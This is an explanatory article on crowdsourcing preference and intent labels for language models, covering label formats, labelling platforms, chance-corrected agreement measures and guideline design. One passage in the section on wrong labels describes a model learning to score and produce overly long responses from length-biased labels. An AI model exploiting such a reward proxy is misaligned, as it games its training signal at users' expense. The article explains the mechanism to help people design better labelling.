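# Crowdsourcing preference and intent labels: writing guidelines that produce reliable agreement

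## What does it mean to crowdsource preference and intent labels?

Crowdsourcing means paying many people, usually through an online platform, to do small tasks. Developers of language models (programs that generate text in response to a written prompt) buy two kinds of label this way. A preference label is a judgement of which of two or more model outputs is better. An intent label is a judgement of what the user wanted, chosen from a list of categories. Developers use preference labels to train and evaluate models, and intent labels to learn what people use models for.

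An annotator is anyone who assigns labels. A crowd worker is an annotator who works through an online platform and has no special training in the subject. The guideline is the annotators' written instructions on what to judge, which criteria to use, and how to handle doubtful cases.

In a well-documented early project at OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used their labels to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

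### One item, from prompt to dataset

Ouyang and colleagues include a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career among their sample prompts. Suppose a model produces two outputs. Output A lists five ideas, each in one short line. Output B gives three ideas, each developed in a practical paragraph.

The guideline asks workers to choose the output that follows the user's instruction and helps the user most. One worker chooses A because the user asked for five ideas and B has only three. A second worker chooses B, reasoning that someone who has lost interest in a job will get more from three developed ideas than from five slogans. Neither worker was careless; they disagree because the guideline doesn't say which criterion takes priority when the two conflict.

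The researchers now decide what enters the dataset, and neither worker sees that decision. They may ask a third worker and keep the majority choice. If that is A, the dataset gains one row containing the prompt, A as the chosen output, and B as the rejected one, with no record of the second worker's opinion. They may instead send the item to a more trusted annotator (adjudication) or store every vote. If they had paid for only one label per item, they would not have learned of the disagreement.

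Such items are common. The contractors who labelled the InstructGPT training data agreed with each other on only 72.6% of comparisons.

### Forms of the two labels

The pairwise choice in this example is the simplest preference label. Developers also ask for rankings and ratings. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), annotators in early work often picked only the best output from a set, which left the order of the others unknown. Ranking all the outputs records that order. Ouyang and colleagues showed each annotator between four and nine outputs to the same prompt. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise choices, so ranking four outputs gives 6 and ranking nine gives 36.

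Ranking saves labour, but if an annotator misreads the best of nine outputs and puts it last, that one mistake makes eight of the 36 pairs wrong. The pairs are also less informative than 36 separate judgements would be. When the InstructGPT team shuffled all the pairs into one pool, the model they trained on them overfitted (it learned the particular examples and did worse on new ones) after a single pass. They solved this by processing all pairs from one prompt together.

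A rating gives each output its own score. The InstructGPT contractors rated every output from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice, before ranking the set. Unlike a choice between two outputs, ratings show whether the better one is any good. But one person's 5 may be another's 6. Some projects combine ratings and comparisons by asking how strongly the annotator prefers the winner, "slightly" or "much". Projects also need a rule for ties. The InstructGPT researchers encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality, then dropped them from training.

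For intent, the same contractors sorted prompts into ten use cases. Generation of new text made up 45.6%, open question answering 12.4% and brainstorming 11.2%; the rest fell under chat, rewriting, summarization, classification, closed question answering, extraction and "other". The names don't always make the boundaries clear. In the team's sample list, for example, a request to translate a sentence into Spanish counts as rewriting. Classification and question answering, the main tasks in public research datasets, made up only about 18% of what customers asked for. The team offered this as one reason why models trained on those datasets did worse with its annotators.

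Annotators who label intent see only the user's message, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that an annotator's reading may differ from what the user meant. They told annotators to skip very unclear prompts, and 7.9% of the prompts in their test set were marked "intent unclear". Preference labels have the same problem, because an annotator must decide what the user wanted before judging which career advice is better.

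### What a wrong label does

People cannot judge every output a language model produces during training, so developers train a second model to score the outputs instead. This reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns one number, r. The developers then adjust the language model so that its outputs receive higher numbers.

The link between the numbers and the human choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

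P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more probable. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the recorded choice.

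Suppose a reward model gives output A a score of 2 and output B a score of 1, which implies a 0.73 probability that an annotator prefers A. If the worker correctly chooses A, the penalty is 0.31 and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If a careless worker chooses B, the penalty is 1.31 and training narrows the gap. The strength of each adjustment equals the probability the model gave to the option the worker did not choose, which is 0.73 for the wrong label and 0.27 for the right one. At these scores, one wrong label cancels between two and three correct ones.

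Over many labels, the damage depends on the pattern of the errors. Suppose 90% of careful annotators would prefer A in a certain type of comparison. The score gap that fits this best is the natural logarithm of 90/10, about 2.2. If random mistakes flip one label in five, A wins only 74% of the time in the data, and the fitted gap falls to about 1.05. The reward model still ranks A higher, but by too small a margin. Errors that all favor the same kind of output are worse. If hurried workers always pick the longer output, the reward model learns to score length, and the language model learns to write overly long responses.

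### The Mechanical Turk model of work

For two decades, Amazon Mechanical Turk was the standard place to buy such labels. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Mechanical Turk Revisited*, Amazon's engineers could not write software to remove duplicate products from the company's site, so a manager, Venky Harinarayan, devised a system that split the job into small pieces and sent them to people over the internet. Amazon opened the system to other businesses in 2005.

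According to Amazon's *FAQs*, a requester posted a Human Intelligence Task, a single self-contained question with a reward. A worker accepted it, followed the instructions and submitted an answer. The requester then had 30 days to approve the work and pay, or to reject it as wrong. A worker who objected could write to the requester through a web form, though some requesters did not check for messages every day. Approval rates counted towards the Masters qualification, which gave access to restricted tasks.

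*A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) recorded 2,676 workers on 3.8 million tasks and found median earnings of about $2 an hour. Only 4% of workers earned more than $7.25 an hour. The average requester paid over $11 an hour, but low-paying requesters posted far more of the work. Workers also spent unpaid time looking for tasks and doing tasks that requesters rejected.

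These terms suited transcription, which has right and wrong answers, better than they suited preference. A worker unsure how to weigh five slogans against three developed ideas had no quick way to ask, earned nothing for time spent thinking, and risked a rejection for guessing differently from the requester, so the guideline had to answer every question in advance.

Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers in July 2026. It closed the service permanently on 30 September, as Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026) confirm. Two other Amazon products lost the same workforce that day: SageMaker Ground Truth, for labelling data, and Augmented AI, for human review of machine decisions. Their customers can still use the other two kinds of workforce listed in AWS's *Workforces*, a vendor's staff or workers they recruit themselves. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After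 21 Years* (2026) reported that Amazon gave no specific reason for the closure and named no replacement.

Researchers relied on Mechanical Turk until shortly before it closed. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowds, 47% had used Mechanical Turk and 53% had used its rival Prolific. Much of the published evidence on crowd labelling therefore comes from a marketplace that no longer exists, where workers had unusually little contact with the people who wrote their instructions.

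### Where the labels come from now

On Prolific and CloudResearch Connect, which developed around academic surveys and experiments, the client still posts the task, sets the reward and reviews the submissions. Their rules protect workers better than Amazon's did. Prolific lets clients reject work only on listed grounds, and it approves and pays for any submission that the client has not reviewed after 21 days. Connect opened in July 2022. Its workers are adults in the United States whom CloudResearch recruits and vets itself, according to the company's *Connect FAQs*. CloudResearch told participants in *Connect Keeps Getting Better! Learn about New Updates* (2024) that it had raised Connect's minimum pay from $6 an hour. Both platforms charge clients a fee on top of workers' pay. At the rates in Prolific's *What is your pricing?*, a company that pays workers $70 owes $100 in total.

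Scale AI and Surge AI are vendors that recruit annotators through their own sites and supply model developers with the resulting labels. Surge's founder, Chen (2020), introduced the company in *Surge* as "MTurk 2.0" with a selected workforce, and the entry *Surge AI* on Kris Yotam's wiki lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic as customers. Surge's worker site is DataAnnotation, whose *Frequently Asked Questions* say that applicants begin with a Starter Assessment. Scale's worker site is Outlier, whose *Outsmart Artificial Intelligence with Your Human Brilliance* invites people to rank model outputs as freelancers. A mathematician who works there mentions community channels and office hours for questions. Upwork is a general freelance marketplace where clients interview and hire candidates directly.

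| Supplier | Screening | Contact | Advertised pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | Client filters participants by profile | Client runs the study and reviews submissions | At least $8; $12 recommended |
| CloudResearch Connect | Company vets people at sign-up and monitors them afterwards | Client runs the study and reviews submissions | At least $7.50; about $10 on average |
| Scale AI (Outlier) | Identity check and skill assessment | Vendor's channels and office hours | Up to $15 for general work, up to $50 for mathematicians |
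| Surge AI (DataAnnotation) | Starter Assessment | Vendor's site, where workers choose projects | From $20 for general work, $40 for science, $50 for licensed professionals |
| Upwork | Client's own interview | Direct | Negotiated; at least $3 |

The pay figures in the table come from the companies themselves, and some are minimums while others are maximums. The Mechanical Turk record shows that a worker's actual hourly earnings can fall far below what a typical client offers. How much contact workers have with a client also depends partly on the client. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, found their contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, trained them for the project, and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

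### The stages of a project

A labelling project has eight stages, and mistakes are easier to fix in the early ones. Researchers who notice a missing rule in a pilot can add a sentence to the guidelines, but if they notice it after collection, they need thousands of new labels.

1. Define what the label is for. The InstructGPT team needed two definitions of "better". Annotators put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.
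2. Draft the guideline, with criteria, examples and a rule for conflicts between criteria. The rule in the final InstructGPT evaluation favoured the more truthful and harmless output, unless the other was much more helpful, only slightly worse on those two counts, and the stakes were low.
3. Pilot it. A few annotators label a small batch and the researchers read the disagreements. The clash over the career advice would come to light here.
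4. Revise the guideline and pilot again. The InstructGPT team gave up asking whether an output was "potentially harmful", because the answer took too much guesswork about how someone would use it, and asked narrower questions instead. It also went on changing its questions during the project, with the result that some prompts lack answers to some of them.
5. Select workers, commonly by comparing their labels on a trial set with the researchers' own.
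6. Collect the labels, and answer workers' questions as they arise.
7. Audit the labels: measure agreement, reread a sample, and look for signs of haste or of workers who let a language model answer for them.
8. Build the validation and test sets, on which the developers will tune and judge the finished model. Ouyang and colleagues divided their prompts by user, so that nobody whose prompts were in the training data also appeared in the test set.

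## How is agreement between annotators measured, and how much is high?

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. The 72.6% from the InstructGPT project is a raw rate. Two people picking at random between two outputs would already match half the time, so the figure is less impressive than it looks. Statisticians have proposed several scores that correct for this, and most of them share one form:

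score = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On a chance-corrected measure of agreement, a score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative score means worse than chance. These measures differ mainly in how they estimate chance agreement.

### Two annotators

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, compares two annotators who labelled the same items. Suppose two workers judge the same 100 pairs of outputs:

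| | Worker 2 chose A | Worker 2 chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 chose A | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Worker 1 chose B | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 57 | 43 | 100 |

The two workers agree on 73 of the 100 pairs, with both choosing A on 45 and B on 28. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if each kept the same totals but assigned labels without reading anything. Both would choose A on 0.60 × 0.57 = 34.2% of pairs and B on 0.40 × 0.43 = 17.2%, for a total of 51.4%. Kappa is (0.73 − 0.514)/(1 − 0.514), or about 0.44, which means their agreement is a little less than halfway from chance to perfect.

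Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, which is wasteful on an ordered scale, where a 6 against a 7 matters less than a 1 against a 7. Cohen's weighted kappa of 1968 gives partial credit for near misses. In its quadratic form, the cost of a mismatch grows with the square of the distance. On a scale with k steps, labels i and j cost (i − j)²/(k − 1)², and

quadratic-weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed cost)/(average cost expected by chance)

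Suppose two workers rate 100 outputs from 1 to 3 and agree on 60 of them, 20 at each rating. If their ratings of the other 40 differ by one step, spread evenly over the four possible one-step mismatches, plain kappa is 0.39 and weighted kappa is 0.67. If one worker instead rates each of those 40 a 1 and the other rates it a 3, with each worker giving the 1 half the time, plain kappa is almost the same (0.38) but weighted kappa falls to 0.

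Weighted kappa should be interpreted carefully when annotators rate preference strength. On a five-point scale from "A much better" (1) through "about the same" (3) to "B much better" (5), "A slightly better" and "B slightly better" are two steps apart, and so are "A much better" and "about the same". Quadratic weights give both mismatches a penalty of 0.25, but only the first reverses the winner. A project that trains only on the winner should also compute agreement on the winner alone.

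### Many annotators and missing labels

Crowd projects rarely have the same two people label everything. Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, handles larger groups by looking at pairs of annotators within each item. If n annotators label item i, and n_ij of them choose category j, the agreement on that item is

P_i = Σ_j n_ij(n_ij − 1) / (n(n − 1))

If three workers judge the two sets of career advice and split two to one, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so P_i is 1/3. Averaging P_i over all items gives the observed agreement. To calculate chance agreement, the researcher pools all the labels, squares each category's share and adds the squares. The method requires the same number of labels on every item and does not account for any order among the categories.

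Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, counts disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement)/(disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha lets the researcher choose how much each disagreement counts. For unordered categories, every mismatch counts as 1, and for ratings, a mismatch can count as the squared difference. Alpha also works when some labels are missing. It uses whatever pairs of labels each item has, so an item with a single label contributes nothing. The 2025 study *In Crowd Veritas*, in which crowd workers judged the truthfulness of statements, used alpha because it had ten workers and an ordered scale. Agreement was very low, with alpha between 0.02 and 0.08.

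*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) reviews these measures and their uses. The table follows that review, except that Fleiss' formula also works for two annotators.

| Measure | Annotators | Ordered scale | Missing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Two, or an average over pairs | No | Only shared items count |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | No | No |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | Two | Yes | No |
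| Fleiss' kappa | Any number, equal on every item | No | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number | Yes | Yes |

The choice of coefficient makes little difference on simple data. For the 100 comparisons above, Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa are both 0.444 and alpha is 0.447. James calls alpha and Cohen's kappa equivalent for two annotators with unordered categories and no missing labels, which is very nearly right. They differ slightly because alpha pools the two workers' labels and adjusts for the limited number of labels.

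### Why a rare label can produce a low kappa

Suppose the two workers now mark 100 outputs as harmless or harmful. Both say harmless on 92 and harmful on one. Only the second says harmful on four, and only the first does on three. They agree on 93% of the outputs, far more often than in the preference example. But the first worker says harmless 96% of the time and the second 95%, so chance alone would give 0.96 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.05 = 91.4% agreement. Kappa is (0.93 − 0.914)/(1 − 0.914), or about 0.19.

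Kappa can be close to zero even when annotators almost always agree. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether an assistant can tell when a remembered user preference applies. Two annotators checked 200 of its pairs of situations. When asked whether each pair was properly controlled, one accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5%, but chance agreement was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0. When asked whether the user's request was natural and answerable, one rejected three of the 400 situations and the other rejected six, with no overlap. They agreed on 97.75%, and kappa was −0.010. On a third question, both accepted all 400 items, so kappa was undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. When they judged whether candidate replies were acceptable, both answers were common, and a lower raw agreement of 87.7% gave a kappa of 0.73.

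Alpha behaves the same way. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, applied coding rules to 100 texts from each of 14 political-science studies. Two of the tasks make a neat comparison:

| Concept to detect | Mean raw agreement | Alpha | Implied chance disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western dysfunction | 88.7% | 0.392 | about 19% |
| Fiscal policy | 88.0% | 0.734 | about 45% |

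The three coders disagreed about equally often on the two tasks. But mentions of Western dysfunction were rare, so people labelling at random would seldom have disagreed, and the same amount of disagreement lowered alpha much more. Nakamura and colleagues warn that in such cases changing a single label can shift alpha dramatically. Kappa shifts in the same way in the harmless-or-harmful example: if the first worker changes one answer to agree with the second that an output is harmful, raw agreement rises by one point, to 94%, and kappa doubles to 0.37.

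Many researchers treat the low score as a flaw in kappa. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports kappas of 0.000 in subsets where one annotator gave every item the dominant label, and calls them deflated. It therefore also reports AC1, which Kilem Gwet proposed in 2001. With two labels, AC1 sets chance agreement at 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of the rare label. In the harmful-output example, p is 0.045, so chance agreement is 8.6% and AC1 is 0.92. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) instead uses prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, which sets chance agreement at 50% when there are two labels and gives 0.86 in the same example.

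The same 100 outputs therefore score 0.19, 0.86 or 0.92, depending on the statistic, and the right choice depends on what the labels are for. Between them, the two workers flagged eight outputs as harmful and agreed on only one, so a developer who wants to find harmful outputs cannot rely on them. The low kappa reflects this problem, while AC1 obscures it. A developer who only wants to know how often a second opinion would change a label can use the raw agreement of 93%. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside alpha and kappa because skewed labels are common in safety work. Reporting agreement on each label separately also helps. The two workers used "harmful" nine times in all and matched on two of those uses, or 22%; for "harmless" the figure is 96%.

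### Rates that preference projects have reported

This problem mostly doesn't affect preference labels, because projects can shuffle the order of the two outputs so that A and B win about equally often. Chance agreement is then close to one divided by the number of options. The last column of the table below uses that assumption, which gives the score that Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein proposed in 1954.

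The oldest figures come from OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Workers hired through Scale AI picked the happiest of four story continuations or the best of four summaries of a Reddit post. In 2020, another OpenAI project asked people to choose between two summaries of a Reddit post.

| Who agreed with whom | Date | Options | Raw agreement | Score above chance |
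|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, story continuations | 2019 (history) | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| Workers, Reddit summaries | 2019 (history) | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| The researchers themselves, same two tasks | 2019 (history) | 4 | 62% and 61% | 0.49 and 0.48 |
| Labelers, Reddit summaries | 2020 (history) | 2 | 72% in training data, 73% in evaluation | 0.44 and 0.46 |
| The researchers themselves, Reddit summaries | 2020 (history) | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
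| InstructGPT training labelers | 2022 (history) | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT held-out labelers | 2022 (history) | 2 | 77.3% | 0.55 |

InstructGPT's held-out labelers, who produced none of the training data, agreed with each other more often than the training labelers did. The held-out labelers had not taken the screening test that the training labelers passed, so screening cannot explain their higher rate of agreement.

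The two-way rates are mostly in the low seventies, but each is an average over easy and hard items, so a team could raise its overall rate by choosing easier pairs. In the 2020 project, agreement between labelers and researchers ran from about 65% to about 85%. It was lowest when the least proficient labelers compared two outputs of the same model, and highest when the most proficient compared a model's summary with a human-written one. Agreement also varies with the type of task. In *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), annotators from Prolific compared replies to 11 kinds of instruction, and human agreement ranged from 59.5% on open questions to 74.3% on reasoning over numerical data.

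The agreement rate also depends on how it is counted. *HREF* reports an overall rate of 67.0%, which is how often one annotator matched the most common answer of three others, with "tie" allowed. Comparing against the most common answer tends to raise the rate, because that answer is less erratic than one person's, while allowing ties tends to lower it. The 2020 team left out comparisons on which either person was indifferent. Some teams discard outlying annotators before they count, which by itself raises agreement.

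Agreement rates for two-way and four-way choices are the hardest to compare. Part of the difference between them comes from chance agreement, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four. Corrected for chance, the researchers' 62% agreement on the best of four options becomes 0.49, slightly higher than the 0.45 for the InstructGPT labelers' 72.6% agreement on two.

Agreement on pairs and agreement on the best output measure different things, so the correction is not enough to make the two rates comparable. Suppose two people rank four outputs identically, except that they swap the top two. They agree on five of the six possible pairs, or 83%, but disagree on the best output. Now suppose they choose the same best output but rank the other three in opposite orders. They agree on only three of the six pairs, no better than chance. Converting one rate into the other requires knowing which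 pairs the annotators disagree on.

### Do people agree with themselves?

Two annotators may disagree because their tastes differ, or because each person's answers vary from day to day. Asking the same person twice separates these causes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own earlier questions. One answer in each pair was written with access to personal memories of them, and the other was not. Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

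When annotators judged the same comparisons a second time, they preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 (68.0%). They chose the same answer again in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called it "much" better (73.9%), but in only 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly" better (58.6%). The scale also allowed "about the same", so some of the changes may have been to a tie rather than to the other answer.

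The sample is only 75 comparisons. If they were independent, the margin of error would run from roughly 57% to 77%, but the true uncertainty is greater because only ten people supplied them. The gap between "slightly" and "much" is in the expected direction, but in a sample this small it could easily be luck.

Even so, the result changes how to interpret agreement between people. Suppose each person has a settled preference on every pair of outputs, reports it with probability q, and otherwise names the other output. Two reports by the same person match when both are correct or both are mistaken, so self-agreement is q² + (1 − q)². A rate of 68% corresponds to q = 0.8, or one mistake in five reports. Two people with identical preferences would also agree on only 68% of pairs. If their preferences matched on 90% of pairs, they would agree on 0.9 × 68% + 0.1 × 32%, or about 64%.

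In this model, two such people disagree mostly because each is inconsistent, and only a little because their tastes differ. More generally, if answers to an item are independent of each other, two people cannot agree with each other more often than, on average, each agrees with themselves. This also limits how well a model can appear to perform when scored against such labels.

The 68% figure does not apply to other projects. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other more often than these ten people agreed with themselves, which is possible because the pairs, the instructions and the treatment of ties all differed. Each project would need to measure how often its own annotators agree with themselves, by repeating some items after they have had time to forget their first answers.

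### Where the verbal thresholds come from

Papers often translate a score into a word. The usual scale comes from the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who published it in 1977:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch's label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch drew up their kappa scale to discuss an example about neurologists diagnosing multiple sclerosis, and they called its divisions arbitrary. Krippendorff's thresholds are stricter. He recommends relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8. These thresholds began as the working policy of a 1960s study of television violence that he took part in, and he advised setting them according to how serious a wrong conclusion would be. Later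 summaries tend to omit such qualifications. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, describes values above 0.6 as generally considered acceptable and above 0.8 as strong.

None of the agreement rates in the table of preference projects meets Krippendorff's thresholds. With two equally popular options, an alpha of 0.667 requires raw agreement of about 83%, and 0.8 requires 90%. The InstructGPT labels, at about 0.45, count as "moderate" on one scale and unusable on the other. Even so, people preferred the outputs of the model trained on them to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, and annotators who had supplied none of the training data also clearly favored the model. Training averages over thousands of comparisons, so it can tolerate noise that would invalidate a study that depends on each label. A test set of a few hundred items can tolerate less noise than training can.

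The words also suggest more precision than the data support. In the example with 73% agreement on 100 pairs, kappa is 0.44, but its margin of error runs from about 0.27 to 0.62, which spans "fair" to "substantial". When a label is rare, one changed answer can move the score by a whole category. James recommends reporting confidence intervals and notes that several researchers reject fixed thresholds for subjective tasks. One group has proposed judging a score against a replication of the same task instead.

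Comparing agreement scores within a task is more informative than giving them a label such as "high". In the 2019 project, workers agreed on the happiest continuation 38% of the time and the researchers 62%, so much better agreement was possible on the same question. In the 2020 project, labelers agreed with each other on 72% to 73% of summaries and the researchers on 73%, so making labelers behave more like the researchers would have gained almost nothing. The researchers reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed with each other. Agreement scores assume independent judgments, so the 95% figure is little evidence of reliability, but it suggests that people could settle many of their disagreements once they stated their reasons.

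## Should workers apply one written standard or report their own view?

Whether annotators should settle their disagreements depends on what the labels are for. When the two workers disagreed over the career advice, the researchers could have written a rule to settle it, such as "a number in the request is binding", or kept both answers as information about what people like.

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) named these approaches prescriptive and descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply the standard written in the guideline, even if they disagree with it. In descriptive annotation, they report their own view, and differences between annotators count as data. The terms come partly from linguistics, where prescriptive grammar sets rules for how people should speak and descriptive grammar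 records how they do speak.

### The case for a written standard

A developer who wants a model to behave in one particular way needs labels that reflect that behaviour. For example, a social media company may want a model that applies its content policy to every post. Annotators who find the policy too strict or too lax should still label by it, because otherwise the model will learn a mix of the policy and their objections to it.

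A written standard also makes disagreement useful for quality control. If two people apply the same rule and reach different answers, either one of them misapplied it or the rule is unclear, and researchers can correct either problem. In descriptive projects, where workers report their own views, a dissenting label may be an opinion or a mistake, and researchers can't tell which from the label alone. Röttger and colleagues therefore treat agreement scores as a rough measure of quality in prescriptive projects, but at best as a measure of how subjective the task is in descriptive ones.

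Written standards have drawbacks. Whoever writes a guideline must know the subject and the data, and annotators need time to learn it. No guideline covers every case, so annotators fall back on their own judgement where it has gaps. Too much definition can also do harm. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) retells the story of UCLA researchers who sorted television programmes by violence and concentrated on getting high agreement. They succeeded, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would have chosen.

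### The case for recording people's own views

Sometimes a researcher needs to know how opinion is spread. If 60% of users would prefer the five short ideas and 40% the three developed ones, "A is better" describes those users poorly, and improving the guideline won't make it more accurate.

Röttger and colleagues cite several findings that depend on keeping individual answers. In one project, young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ were more likely than others to rate random social media comments as toxic. In another, opinions on the harm of sexually explicit language varied strongly across eight countries, while people in all eight considered support for mass murder very harmful. A single label per item would have hidden this difference in agreement. With individual answers, a developer can also compare a model's behaviour with the range of views and estimate how many users would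 accept it.

The strength of this argument depends on the task. Kraus and Kroll place tasks on a scale of subjectivity. Counting how often the name "Susan" appears in a document has one right answer, so any disagreement is error. Image classification can follow a clear guideline, but some images remain ambiguous. Identifying sexist language requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experience, and here Kraus and Kroll would keep the disagreement.

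Descriptive projects face the same difficulties as opinion surveys. Researchers must decide whose views they want and recruit enough of those people, which can mean dozens or hundreds for each item. One toxicity project that Röttger and colleagues describe had 641 annotators but covered only 15 posts. Most preference projects collect between one and five labels per item, which is too few to estimate how opinion divides on a single pair.

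### Guidelines that choose neither

Many guidelines do not make clear whether workers should apply one written standard or report their own view. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 English-language datasets on hate speech and other abuse and could not clearly assign two of them to either approach. One of the two gave annotators 11 detailed criteria, but one criterion was whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag, which required each annotator to decide what was problematic.

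If guidelines don't say whether annotators should apply a written standard or report their own view, the labels are hard to use. They are a poor basis for training a model to follow a policy, because annotators filled the gaps with their own opinions. They are also a poor survey of opinion, because some annotators were trying to set their opinions aside, and nobody can tell afterwards which labels those annotators produced.

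In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) finds the same problem in preference projects for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). InstructGPT's instructions told annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". An annotator could read this as a request to apply OpenAI's policy, their own sense of the words, or the wider community's standards. Coyne expects such instructions to produce a "fragmented hodgepodge" of labels and suggests that they may partly explain the low agreement in preference projects. This is a conjecture, and InstructGPT is not the clearest example, because its guidelines also had a rule for conflicts between the three criteria and its researchers said openly that they were training the model towards their own preferences.

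### An experiment with three guidelines

Röttger and colleagues tested how much the guideline matters. They randomly assigned 60 Mechanical Turk workers in the UK to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. Every worker labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful, in the same order. To encourage disagreement, the team chose posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one.

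| Group | Question | Other instructions | Average raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | Ignore what other people might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guideline; ignore your own feelings | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | One-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

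The two lower agreement rates are less impressive than they look. Judging by the kappas, workers in both groups would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance, because they gave one label to roughly four posts in five. Paired judgements conflicted 27.5% of the time in the control group and 6.3% of the time with the detailed guideline.

Workers in the control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group and were given a definition of hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one. They still agreed with each other no more than workers who gave their personal opinion, and the posts that divided one group did not differ systematically from those that divided the other. Röttger and colleagues conclude that people with little instruction tend to apply their own views. A developer who writes a one-sentence definition of "helpful" may therefore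 be collecting workers' opinions without knowing it, and without having selected the workers as one would select survey respondents.

The detail in the guideline probably explains the high agreement, since asking about "criteria" had no visible effect by itself. However, the prescriptive group's prompt also included an instruction to judge objectively and disregard personal feelings, which the control group's prompt lacked. That instruction alone is unlikely to have raised kappa from 0.15 to 0.78, but the experiment cannot separate its effect from the guideline's.

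The experiment measured agreement, not correctness. A guideline that told workers to mark every post containing a swear word as hateful might have produced an even higher kappa. The task was also simpler than most preference labelling. It is easier to write rules for deciding whether one short post meets a set of criteria than for deciding which of two long answers is better, when one may be more accurate and the other clearer.

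### Projects that left "helpful" to the workers

For preference labels, the closest thing to a comparison comes from two 2022 projects. InstructGPT's researchers specified what they wanted. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic wanted to test a training method, not define good behaviour, and mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit".

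Their workers talked with a model and, at each turn, chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The team selected its regular workers mainly for how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and did not filter workers by agreement. It hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

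Bai and colleagues labelled about 320 of the comparisons themselves and matched the workers on about 63%, which they called poor. Corrected for chance, this agreement is about 0.26, against 0.45 among InstructGPT's training labelers. The first figure compares researchers with workers, while the second compares workers with each other. The items also differed, and Bai and colleagues suspected that their 320 were an unrepresentative sample. Because of these differences, the gap can't be confidently credited to the guideline.

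The instructions were also more detailed than "as they see fit" suggests. Workers on the helpfulness task had a link to a longer page with worked examples. The page asked them to imagine the help a friend or an expert would give, to choose a button near the middle when two replies were equally good, and never to reward invented facts or websites. The researchers also discussed difficult cases with their regular workers in a chat channel. Even so, workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, so an explicit rule with examples was not enough to make them check.

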